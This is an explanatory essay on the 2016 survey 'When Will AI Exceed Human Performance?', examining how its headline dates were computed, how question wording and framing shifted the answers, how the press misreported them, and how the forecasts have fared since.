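# Press headlines and the caveats of the 2016 survey "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?"

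## What the survey asked and how its answers became dates

In May and June 2016, a few hundred machine learning researchers answered an online questionnaire about when machines would be able to do what people do. Researchers from AI Impacts (a small research group in Berkeley), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yale wrote the questionnaire. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results the following May. News outlets in many countries repeated the dates in its abstract, which had machines outperforming people at driving trucks by 2027, at writing a bestselling book by 2049, and at everything in 45 years.

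The team calculated each of those dates from the probabilities that two dozen to a couple of hundred people wrote down. The resulting year may be one that none of them had in mind. To judge the headlines, a reader needs to know what the team asked and what it did with the answers.

### Who answered

The team wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) responded. Each respondent got a random subset of the questions, so none of the paper's figures is based on answers from all 352.

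Four in five of those invited did not answer, and people with strong views about AI may have been keener to take part. To reduce this bias, the invitation left out the survey's topic and offered payment for roughly 12 minutes' work. Grace and colleagues also compared respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. (They count 406 respondents here, not 352, and do not explain the difference.) They call the gaps between the groups small, which seems right for where people had studied but a little generous for standing in the field. Non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years since starting a PhD, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents, and both differences are too large to put down to chance. The survey therefore leaned towards junior researchers, but this probably had little effect on the dates, because neither citations nor seniority predicted when a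 respondent expected machines to overtake people. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that public profiles cannot show whether enthusiasts answered more often than sceptics.

### Three sets of questions

The first set of questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, includes two further instructions for respondents: to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", which meant considering what machines could do, whether or not anyone was using them for it.

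A smaller group of respondents got questions about jobs instead. They estimated when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher) could be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for that too. The survey asked them about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, only after these questions.

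The third set covered 32 narrow tasks, called "milestones", such as writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade. Each person saw four, drawn at random, and some tasks received as few as 24 answers. The survey defined feasibility more exactly here. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to.

In the published dates, full automation of labor comes 77 years after HLMI, although the two seem nearly equivalent. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Consistent answers would therefore put full automation no later than HLMI.

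The survey also split respondents by how it asked for a date. It asked half of them in how many years they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI existing (the "fixed-probabilities" wording in the paper). It asked the other half how likely HLMI was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" wording). For jobs and tasks, the fixed-years questions used 10, 20 and 50 years. The 40 was a typo for 50, according to AI Impacts' fuller account of the results, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

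The fixed-years wording consistently produced later forecasts, although a person with settled beliefs would express the same beliefs under either wording. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged over the two.

### From three answers to one year

Whichever wording a respondent saw, the result was three pairs of a year and a probability. Someone might put 10% at 15 years, 50% at 40 and 90% at 100. These are three points on a curve that gives, for every future year, the probability that the event has happened by then. To fill in the rest of it the team used a gamma curve, a standard shape for waiting times, which starts at zero and can have a long tail. Two numbers determine a gamma curve. For each respondent the team chose the two that minimised the sum, over the three points, of

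(p − F(t))²

where p is the probability the respondent attached to year t and F(t) is the height of the curve there.

A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points, so this step already distorts some people's answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 repeat of the survey and found fits that matched two of a respondent's points but missed the third badly. Replacing the gamma curves with ones that hit all three points barely changed the combined result, so better fits would not have changed the headlines.

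The averaging matters more. For every future year the team took the height of each respondent's curve and computed the plain mean:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

This average is the aggregate forecast, and each published date is the year it reaches 50%. For HLMI that happens 45 years after 2016.

An averaged forecast can hide disagreement. Suppose the survey had only two respondents. Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Ben gives the same probabilities for 50, 100 and 200 years. If a gamma curve is fitted to each person's answers and the two curves are averaged, the result reaches 50% after about 26 years. A newspaper could then report that experts expect HLMI in 26 years, even though Ana's curve puts the chance by then at about 98% and Ben's at about 2%. The date would be practically the same if both had put that chance at 50%.

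The date is also sensitive to who is in the sample. Between year 20 and year 40 the average rises only from roughly 46% to 53%, because Ana's curve has nearly finished rising and Ben's has barely begun. Adding a second respondent like Ana would move the 50% point to about 14 years, and adding a second like Ben instead would move it to about 70. One person could not move the date that much in a sample of hundreds, but a change in the proportion of people who answer like Ana or like Ben could.

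Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the 2023 answers on full automation. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%. The HLMI answers were also lopsided, but without two such clear camps. For 2016, Grace and colleagues report large variation between individuals and plot a few randomly chosen individual curves behind the average. They also plot a 95% confidence band around the average, which is easy to misread. The band shows how much the average might have changed with a different sample of respondents. In Adamczewski's 2023 data, a band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would have covered nearly the whole chart.

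The word "median" can also mislead. In the paper's timeline of "median estimates", it appears to mean the point where the averaged curve reaches 50%, as Grace (2017) explained in *Some survey results!* on the AI Impacts blog. It does not mean the middle respondent's answer. That simple median was 40 years for HLMI under the fixed-probabilities wording.

### The abstract

Most reporters, one assumes, worked from the abstract, and its two central sentences bring together figures from all three sets of questions.

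| Question set | What respondents dated | Figures in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Machines able to do every task | 45 years |
| Occupations | Machines able to do a given job, then all jobs | Truck driving 2027, retail 2031, surgery 2053, all jobs 120 years |
| Narrow tasks | A leading lab able to get a machine to do the task within a year | Translation 2024, school essays 2026, bestselling book 2049 |

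The abstract does not mention these groups, and the first of the two sentences gives no probability. It states that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years" and lists activities with a year in brackets after each. Each year is the point at which the aggregate forecast reaches 50%, so AI was as likely to reach that milestone later as sooner, and "will" is a strong word for even odds. The phrase "50% chance" appears only in the next sentence, where it applies to all tasks and all jobs.

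The list also extends beyond the ten years stated in its introduction. Ten years from the survey is 2026, and ten years from publication is 2027. Even by the later date, only three of the six examples qualify (translation, essays and trucks). The other three are dated 2031, 2049 and 2053. The general claim was sound, since the aggregate forecast put 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, but the examples included several that respondents expected much later.

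The paper's abstract gives no ranges, although the body does. A chart there shows the span from a 25% to a 75% chance for each selected item, and the text gives a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years. The abstract mentions disagreement only once, when it says that Asian respondents expected the dates for all tasks and all jobs much sooner than North Americans did. This does show that answers differed, but it could lead readers to think each region held a single view, when opinion also varied widely among individuals.

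The abstract gives the 45 years for "all tasks" and the 120 for "all human jobs" in one sentence. Both questions were about what machines could do, and respondents had been told to leave out adoption. Readers who have not seen the definitions may naturally but wrongly conclude that machines will first become better than us and then, after a lifetime of slow adoption, take over the work. The body of the paper calls the two questions "logically similar". If the abstract had included that phrase, reporters could have seen that the 75-year gap was a puzzle about the answers and not a forecast of a transition.

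Limited space could justify any one of these omissions from the abstract, but keeping them all after the coverage had appeared is harder to defend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), as published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, has the same abstract without the citation numbers. The authors submitted this version in August 2017, two months after the main burst of articles, and they revised other parts of the paper. They toned down a claim about the sample, added a comparison with a newer survey and corrected a table. The first version of the table had given the surgeon's figures to the truck driver, the truck driver's to the retail salesperson and the retail salesperson's to the surgeon.

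### How far the dates travelled

Nearly a year passed between the last questionnaire and the first public version of the paper. Grace said the team did not want to spoil the newsworthiness of its results for academic publishers. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 24 May 2017, and articles followed within days. On 4 June the British radio station LBC (2017) told its audience that AI would be able to beat humans at everything in under 50 years, and its opening lines did not mention odds. Its examples for the coming decade were translation and delivery driving, though, so it handled the "ten years" more carefully than the abstract had.

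Grace's blog post came out on 8 June, two weeks after reporters had needed its explanations. She warned that the dates in the abstract came from three different sets of questions. Two of the sets seemed to show a large framing effect (a difference in answers caused by how a question is put), and nobody knew which of those two the questions about narrow tasks resembled more. She also included a version of the timeline chart coloured by question set.

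AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets and blogs that covered the survey, among them the BBC, Newsweek, the Daily Mail and New Scientist. Most only summarised the findings, but The Register and the blog Slate Star Codex noted how widely the estimates varied, and Yahoo cautioned that predictions about distant technology tend to be imprecise. The list is far from complete. Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research papers in the news and on social media, had counted 137 news stories and 4,708 tweets by 15 November, according to NISO's *Altmetric Reveals Most-mentioned Articles of 2017* (2017). The Centre for the Governance of AI's entry for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists the paper as the 16th most discussed article of 2017.

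## "AI will outperform humans at everything in 45 years"

New Scientist converted the 45 years into a calendar year. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems blog, summarised the magazine's report as a prediction that AI would outperform humans on every task around 2060. The blogger disagreed, arguing that computers of the present kind would never write good poems, do philosophy or show compassion. Elon Musk also disagreed, suggesting 2030 or 2040 instead. Both were disputing a forecast the researchers had not made, since the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2061 and therefore an equal chance that at least one task would still be beyond machines.

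Several outlets printed the 50% odds, but further down the article. AI Business opened with AI beating humans at everything by 2060 and gave the odds in the next paragraph. *AI will outperform humans in all tasks in just 45 years* (2017), apparently a copy of the Daily Mail's article, has the 50% in its bullet points for both tasks and jobs, but in its headline AI "will" outperform humans in all tasks and "could" take over every job in the next century. The Press Trust of India, in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence may outperform humans in all aspects by 2060*, used "could" for the tasks and "will" for the jobs, although the odds were 50% for both. The World Economic Forum (2017) republished an article that gave dates without odds, with all tasks by 2051 and all jobs by 2136. The first date is wrong, presumably a slip for 2061.

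Axios' *A timeline of when AI could outperform humans* (2017) gave the 50% probability for both dates in its text. But it also presented as certain that, once machines could do every task, AI systems would "rapidly become superior to humans". The survey had asked about this, and the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people within two years of HLMI.

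Other outlets blurred what the survey had asked. According to AI Impacts, Tech Republic's takeaways included a 50% chance of AI exceeding human capability at all jobs within 45 years, and a 50% chance of AI automating all jobs within 122. The 45-year figure comes from the question about tasks. Applying it to jobs makes the remaining 77 years look like a period of slow adoption. A headline credited to El País, among the links below Grace's blog post, stated that machines would not pension us off until 2140 and left out the survey's earlier date of 2060.

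### Four groups, four answers

The aggregate forecast for full automation of labor reaches 10% after 20 years and 50% only after 122, compared with nine and 45 years for HLMI. Curve fitting and averaging helped to produce these figures, but they did not create the gap. It is just as plain in the simple medians, the middle answers that people typed in, which AI Impacts tabulated:

| Question | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Longest period asked about |
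|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% within 40 years |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% within 50 years |

(The paper has 100 years where this table has 90. AI Impacts gives 100 as the median for a different question, about the job that each respondent expected to be among the last to go, so someone may have copied the wrong row.)

In the HLMI row, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance 40 years away, while the fixed-years group gave only a 30% chance within 40 years. A regression in Grace and colleagues' supplement estimates that, other things equal, respondents with the fixed-years wording gave dates about 1.4 times as far away.

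Asking about jobs instead of tasks changed the answers much more. The two groups asked about tasks gave median chances of 50% and 30% that machines could do everything within 40 years. The two groups asked about jobs gave medians of only 10% and 3%, even though their period was 50 years. Both periods end roughly when the headlines say AI will outperform humans at everything.

Grace highlighted the 20-year figures, where 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation differ by a factor of a thousand. That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because near zero it depends heavily on whether people type 0.1, 0.01 or 0, and the difference in probability is about ten percentage points. The way people type small numbers cannot explain why one group said 50% and another 3%.

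The respondents seem not to have known how much their forecasts differed. More than half guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Many of the experts made the same mistake as journalists who treated the 45-year figure as a consensus.

### Could machines master every task before every job?

In the aggregate forecasts, full automation comes 77 years after HLMI. This is puzzling because, if jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job. Full automation could come before HLMI, since people also do unpaid tasks, and machines might still fail at one of those after mastering every job.

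The step from tasks to jobs is the weak one. Someone might be able to do each thing a head teacher does and still be a bad head teacher, because the job also requires knowing which of them to do next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the 2023 repeat of the survey, calls the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable" and says only that HLMI would imply full automation or suggest that it was close. But the survey's definition leaves little room for the objection, because it describes automating an occupation as building machines "to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. This treats an occupation as a task, so "every task" already includes occupations. Even on a looser reading, knowing what to do next would have to be an extraordinarily hard problem to take another 77 years to solve.

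Peter McCluskey (2017), an investor who blogs about AI, noticed the oddity from the abstract alone in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, eight days after the paper appeared. He then compared the two definitions to see whether their wording could explain it. The definition of HLMI requires "unaided" machines, while the second, as the paper prints it, does not. The second also requires only that machines "could be built", not that they already exist. Both differences ought to make HLMI the later of the two, but respondents expected it sooner.

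McCluskey also considered jobs that consist mostly of having status, such as queen of England or waiter at a restaurant whose customers pay for human service, and jobs that the law protects, such as pumping gas in New Jersey. A machine might do everything these people do and still be unable to hold the job. McCluskey doubted that machine learning researchers would think of such cases while filling in a survey, but there are better reasons to set the idea aside. The questionnaire told respondents to disregard advantages that come simply from being human. That instruction accompanied the HLMI question in 2016 and both questions in the 2023 wording. More importantly, McCluskey read the paper's chart as giving a 50% chance of automating AI researchers in about 88 years, which is 43 years after HLMI. AI research does not depend on human status, and machines that can do every task can do it, so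 more than half of the gap arises without any status-based or legally protected jobs.

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation for the gap. People asked about full automation had just named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached the general question, whereas people asked about HLMI got no such lead-in. The survey never asked about all jobs without first asking about particular ones, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the word "occupation" and how much from the order. The term "framing effect" may wrongly suggest that a single changed phrase caused the gap. It is also unclear which group to believe, because thinking about a particular job may correct a careless answer or make people focus too much on the hardest obstacle they can imagine.

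Grace and colleagues mention another difference. In 2023, and presumably in 2016 too, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or a collapse could consistently have given full automation a lower probability. The fear would have to be extreme, however. If full automation comes no later than HLMI, then

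P(full automation within 20 years) ≥ P(HLMI within 20 years, given no disruption) × P(no disruption)

The 2016 medians are 0.01% for the left side and 10% for the first term on the right, so the chance of no disruption can be at most 0.1%. The typical respondent would therefore have to be at least 99.9% sure of a catastrophe for science within two decades. These medians come from different people, so the calculation is rough, but no plausible correction would make the explanation work.

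The remaining explanation for the gap is that respondents misread the questions. The team suggests that some people may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Both seem plausible, but neither has been tested. The team writes, "We do not know what accounts for this gap".

### Bad faith or guesswork

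McCluskey preferred the explanation that researchers say what their audience wants to hear. On this account, an early date for HLMI suits funders, who want problems that someone can solve within a career, while a late date for automation suits voters, who want to hear that their jobs will last until they retire. McCluskey concluded that most machine learning researchers either are liars or understand the subject too poorly to notice their own estimates shifting in this way.

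The other job answers count against the idea that respondents were trying to calm the public about unemployment. Minutes before putting full automation 90 years away, the same group gave median estimates of 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 for retail salespeople, which would hardly reassure anyone worried about jobs. The criticism that respondents failed to notice the discrepancy between tasks and jobs is also unfair as it stands, because different people answered the two questions and nobody could compare their answers.

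Within the job questions, though, some respondents do seem to have contradicted themselves. AI Impacts reports a median of 90 years until all jobs can be automated, but a median of 100 years for a single job that respondents picked for its difficulty. All jobs cannot become automatable before any one of them does, so if the same people answered both questions and each was consistent, the median for all jobs could not be lower.

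Scott Alexander offered a reading that fits this better on the blog Slate Star Codex in June 2017, arguing that such a large gap makes it hard to credit AI experts with a strong opinion at all. Alexander pointed to individuals in the paper's chart who were practically certain of HLMI by 2035 and others who gave it 20% or less by 2100. Six years later, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the experts' answers to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. Few of those polled can have thought these were different groups. They made up an opinion on the spot, and the friendlier word influenced it. Alexander suggested that many of the AI experts had spent their careers on computer vision or robot arms and had no worked-out model of when machines would overtake people.

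Respondents to the survey reported how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI or something similar. A third answered "a little" or "very little", and 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal". So Alexander's picture fits a good part of the sample but probably not all of it. Even respondents who had thought hard about human-level AI may never have considered when the last job would be automated.

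### The forty-year suspicion

MIT Technology Review questioned the 45-year figure itself. Its article, which Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017) appears to reproduce, recommends treating the figure with caution because 40 years is about the length of a working life. It argues that any change further off than that will come after everyone now working has retired, and so cannot rest on technology that today's experts have practical experience with. AI Impacts took this as a theory about how people choose dates and replied, in its list of press coverage, that it had found no evidence for it.

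If forecasters place HLMI safely after their own retirement, older forecasters should predict earlier dates because they will retire sooner. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* examines the related idea that people predict exciting technologies for the end of their own lifetimes. In a dataset of AI predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI was almost zero (−0.017). Seniority also made no detectable difference in the 2016 survey. That is a weaker test, because the median respondent had been in the field for only six years, so few can have been close to retirement.

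These results are evidence against the idea that people base their forecasts on how long they have until retirement. People of all ages could still be choosing the same respectable number because it is convenient, and a correlation with age would not reveal this. Alexander discusses a version of this called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years away. That is near enough to interest an audience and far enough off that nobody will ask which line of research will get there.

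The suspicion that experts pick dates after their own retirement fits the survey's simple median of 40 years for HLMI, but not the 90 years for full automation. Nor does it fit the 10% chance that respondents gave HLMI of arriving within 15 years, when most of them would still be working. Experts surely have no experience of the technology that will matter in 45 years, but neither does anyone else who forecasts that far ahead. This is a reason for wide ranges, which the respondents gave but the headlines left out.

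### Asia and North America

Many reports also mentioned the difference between Asian and North American respondents, whose aggregate forecasts for HLMI were 30 and 74 years. The article in Robotics Law Journal contrasts "North American researchers" with "researchers from Asia", which a reader could easily take to mean where they worked, but the survey grouped respondents by where they had been undergraduates. Someone with a first degree from Beijing and a job in California counted as Asian, and Grace and colleagues note that many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. The figures therefore cannot show that laboratories in China were more optimistic than those in the United States.

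The misreading is easy to make because the relevant section of the paper is headed "Asians expect HLMI 44 years before North Americans" and doesn't explain the measure until its last sentence. The paper offers no cause for the difference, which was large and statistically significant even though the groups were small (68 people for Asia and 64 for North America).

The difference between regions was still smaller than the effect of asking about jobs instead of tasks. Respondents who had studied in Asia forecast full automation of jobs in 104 years, and those who had studied in North America forecast it in 169. These forecasts were 74 and 95 years later than the same groups' forecasts for tasks (HLMI), on which the two regions differed by 44 years. Asian respondents who were asked about jobs gave a date 30 years later than North Americans who were asked about tasks, although the abstract would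 lead a reader to expect earlier dates from Asian respondents.

### Where the authors put the warnings

Reporters could have found the main caveats in the first public version of the paper. In the main text, Grace and colleagues call the question about jobs "logically similar" to the one about HLMI, report that its forecasts were "much later", and move on to the narrow tasks without further comment. In the supplement, they list the two questions as different framings for eliciting the same prediction. They also report there that the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities wordings produced different answers throughout the survey, and include a chart of the two curves for HLMI.

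McCluskey's post is a fair test of how well this worked. McCluskey had spotted the problem, searched the paper for an explanation and copied out both definitions, but was still left guessing that status jobs or dishonesty might explain it. The paper quotes only the first sentence of the HLMI definition, which cannot have helped. It omits the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", and McCluskey had wondered whether respondents to the job question were thinking of people actually being replaced.

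The paper's discussion section was the natural place for a warning. It opens with the question of why anyone should think AI experts can foresee AI progress, and notes that experts in politics have a poor record of prediction. It then gives reasons for optimism, such as the steady pace of progress in many technologies and the benefits of averaging many people's forecasts. It doesn't mention that the same population gave dates 77 years apart for nearly the same event, although this is the most directly relevant evidence in the data.

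The version that Grace and colleagues published in 2018 has the same gap in its discussion, but it adds a comparison with a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh. Walsh put an almost identical HLMI question to other experts and found medians of 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues give for their own sample. They conclude that their HLMI findings are robust to surveying experts outside machine learning. That may be true, but both surveys would share any bias that the question's wording introduces.

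In her blog post of 8 June, Grace listed the effect of asking about jobs second among the main results and the effect of the fixed-years wording third, both ahead of the regional gap. She also printed the medians for all four groups. The abstract had room for only one source of disagreement, and the authors chose region.

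## "Truck driving by 2027, a bestseller by 2049"

The abstract's list of nearer dates gave reporters something more vivid to write about than machines beating people at everything. Weller and Gould's article *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, which the World Economic Forum republished, opened by telling readers not to expect a human to be driving an 18-wheeler by 2027 or performing delicate surgery by 2053.

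The survey supports a much weaker claim. Its aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance that by 2027 someone could build machines that drive trucks better and more cheaply than people. A reader could accept that forecast and still expect plenty of truck drivers in 2027. Even if the technology arrived on time, hauliers would have to buy the trucks and governments would have to allow them on the road.

Single years also leave out how unsure the respondents were. The paper's chart gives each date a range from 25% to 75% probability, and AI Impacts' tables give a wider one, from 10% to 90%. For truck driving, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 90% chance, or 2021 and 2036. For the bestseller, they were 10 and 50 years, or 2026 and 2066.

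### One list of jobs and tasks

The abstract's list mixes occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, with narrow tasks, such as writing an essay or a bestseller. Grace warned in her blog post that a narrow task should come much earlier than an occupation with a similar name. For example, a machine that proves good theorems has done "math research" but cannot yet do everything a mathematician is employed to do.

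The abstract's dates of 2049 for a bestseller and 2053 for surgery don't show that writing is almost as hard to automate as surgery, because only the surgery date is for a whole job. The writing question required a single novel or short story "good enough" for the New York Times best-seller list, and it was enough if a leading lab could get a machine to produce one within a year. If the survey had asked about the whole job of a novelist, the date would presumably have been later than 2049.

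Several writers missed the distinction between tasks and occupations. The World Economic Forum's *This is when a robot is going to take your job* lists writing a bestselling book as a job, next to surgery and retail. BBC Capital's *How long will it take for your job to be automated?* says computers "could be churning out" bestselling novels by 2049, which suggests many books rather than one. In a June 2017 post, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex picked out AI research, at 80 years, as the hardest item on the list, and wondered whether the experts understood the difficulty of their own work better than that of writing a bestseller. That may be true, but the comparison can't show it, because "AI researcher" was one of the four occupations and the bestseller was a single book.

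The paper's chart also mixes the two kinds of item. Its caption describes every milestone as matching or surpassing a human expert or professional, but the translation question required only a machine about as good as someone fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation".

The bestseller date is also based on very few answers. Grace and colleagues list 27 respondents for that question, compared with 42 each for the school essay and translation questions. If the two wordings were split evenly, about 13 people answered each one.

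### How far the wording moved each date

Only the fixed-probabilities wording asked for the year of a 50% chance, but for most of the headline items the fixed-years answers also imply one, either directly or by interpolation. The bestseller needs interpolation. The median respondent gave it a 25% chance within 20 years and 62.5% within 50, so if the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it reaches 50% after

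20 + 30 × (50 − 25) / (62.5 − 25) = 40 years.

The table compares the two wordings, using the simple medians that AI Impacts published, with the date from the aggregate forecast.

| Job or task | Aggregate forecast | Years to a 50% chance, fixed-probabilities wording | Years to a 50% chance, fixed-years wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 | 7 | 10 |
| High-school essay | 2026 | 7 | 20 |
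| Truck driver | 2027 | 10 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 13.5 | about 17 |
| Go, with limited training | 2034 | 8.5 | about 41 |
| Bestseller | 2049 | 30 | about 40 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 35 | 50 |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 30 | 50 |
| Mathematical research | 2059 | 50 | more than 50 |

Truck driving has the most solid date in the abstract. The estimate is 10 years under either wording of the question, and it varied little by where respondents had studied (10.2 years for Asia, 10.6 for North America and 13.2 for Europe). The essay date is much less solid, because one group gave a 50% chance by 2023 and the other by 2036. The published date of 2026 combines the two.

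It is unclear why the estimate for the essay changed and the estimate for the truck did not. Both questions offered periods of 10, 20 and 50 years, which respondents may have taken as a hint about the sensible range, so that hint does not by itself explain the difference. Some of the gap between the essay medians could be due to chance, because each came from about 20 people.

The wording effect is less regular across the milestones than the paper suggests. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the fixed-probabilities group's median was exactly 10 years, so consistent answers from the fixed-years group would give a 50% chance within 10 years. The fixed-years group gave less than 50% for seven of these milestones, exactly 50% for five, and more than 50% for three. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who later scored the forecasts, also disputed that the fixed-years wording consistently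 produces later dates. It often does, but the effect varies too much to correct the forecast for a single milestone by adding a standard number of years.

### The Go forecast that nobody made

Some articles cited the board game Go as proof that the experts' predictions had already failed. The MIT Technology Review text in Robotics Law Journal said that the experts expected AI to beat humans at Go by about 2027, but that DeepMind's program had done it in "two years rather than 12". InsideHook also gave 2027 and added that the event had "already happened last week", presumably referring to the May 2017 match between the program AlphaGo and the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

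The first such victory came before the survey, so the respondents cannot have been predicting it. Robohub's *Google’s Go-playing AI system beat Korean grandmaster 4 out of 5 games* (2016) reported that AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five in March 2016. The survey opened that May. Both articles date the predictions to 2015, the year of the conferences where the respondents had published.

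The survey asked when a machine could defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The question mentioned AlphaGo to show how far it was from meeting this condition. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, about 2,000 times as many as Lee, who had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. The milestone was about learning as efficiently as a person, so AlphaGo's victories did not count toward it.

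The year was also wrong. The first public version of the paper, which reporters had, already included the limit on training and gave a 50% date 17.6 years away, or about 2034. Neither wording gives 2027 by itself. Perhaps someone read the wrong row of the chart.

Reporters introduced this mistake themselves. The abstract does not mention Go, and the paper's table of milestones lists the item as "Go (same training as human)". AI Impacts' list of coverage credits the technology site ZDNet with explaining the difference, but the blog Human Cusp treated Go as a case of AI arriving much sooner than researchers had predicted.

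### Two gradings from 2023

Grace and colleagues had pointed out that milestones due within a decade would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were. In 2023, two people graded the whole group's median forecasts instead.

Levermore went through all 32 milestones in February 2023 and asked which had been feasible five and a half years after the survey. The median answers implied that about nine would be, and Levermore judged that ten were. The post then gives the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

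(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the milestone was met and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored about 0.26, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well.

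The score slightly overstates the experts' skill. Someone who knew nothing about how the milestones differ and gave each a 30% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the experts, though choosing 30% would have taken luck. The experts did have some idea of which milestones would come first, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones makes the score worse. Levermore's one random shuffle scored 0.31, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

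With only 32 milestones, a single verdict matters. Levermore's first published score was 0.19, and it rose to 0.21 when Levermore decided, after discussion with readers, that AI could after all explain its moves in games. (A second changed verdict, on the game StarcraftII, made no difference, because the forecast for it was 50%.)

Alexander graded the same forecasts later in 2023 and was more impressed. By Alexander's count, the experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. That one was Angry Birds, a video game at which machines still could not beat the best players. Alexander singled out the school essay forecast as "exactly right", since the experts had said 2023 and chatbots began writing good essays that year.

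But the 2023 date comes only from the fixed-probabilities wording. Respondents who saw the fixed-years wording gave the essay a 25% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 20, which makes their date 2036, or 13 years late. The paper's combined date was 2026. Alexander noticed that the wordings disagreed on another milestone, classifying images, but graded every forecast on the fixed-probabilities answers alone. Levermore did the same, but could not yet have used the fixed-years answers, whose earliest deadline was 2026.

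The two graders also disagreed about the essay. Levermore judged in February 2023 that AI could not yet do it, and a teacher who marked two history essays by ChatGPT at around that time gave them 9 out of 20 or less. If Levermore had agreed with Alexander that the experts' essay forecast had come true, the experts' score would have worsened to 0.24. This is because Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that the survey had asked about, so a milestone with even odds after seven years counted as having only a 10% chance after five and a half. The forecast that Alexander graded as very accurate would therefore have been among the worst misses in Levermore's grading.

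### The headline dates at the end of 2026

The first fixed-years deadline passed in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The median respondent had given the truck-driving milestone a 50% chance of being reached by then. Companies have started to haul freight with driverless trucks on a few American routes, but people still drive nearly all 18-wheelers, so the prediction that Weller and Gould drew from the survey will not come true on time. The survey's own forecast is harder to settle. It depends on whether machines could now do the whole job more cheaply than a driver, in all the places and weather that drivers deal with, and success on a few chosen routes does not establish that.

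The surgery forecast is simpler to assess, because no machine can do a surgeon's whole job and few respondents expected one to by now. Their median estimate of the chance by 2026 was 5% under one wording of the question and 10% under the other.

AI can probably now do both the translation and essay tasks. Both graders counted translation as unmet in early 2023, but the standard was an untrained bilingual person, and current chatbots very likely meet it for most widely spoken languages. If so, the published date of 2024 was about right. The essay also had to "pass plagiarism detectors", which in 2016 meant software that looks for copied text. Respondents were not asked about detectors of AI writing.

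The bestseller is harder to judge, because a story can be "good enough" for the list without ever appearing on it, and a machine-written novel might sell well as a curiosity without being good. The best recent evidence is indirect. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked in August on a set of January predictions about AI. The forecaster found that AI agents still wrote poorly, and thought that AI could probably make a simple interactive story as good as the trashiest ones on sale, but clearly not as good as the best. A bestselling novel need not be great literature, but this suggests that the milestone is still some way off, as the survey's respondents expected. Their median estimate for 2026 was a 1% or 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question.

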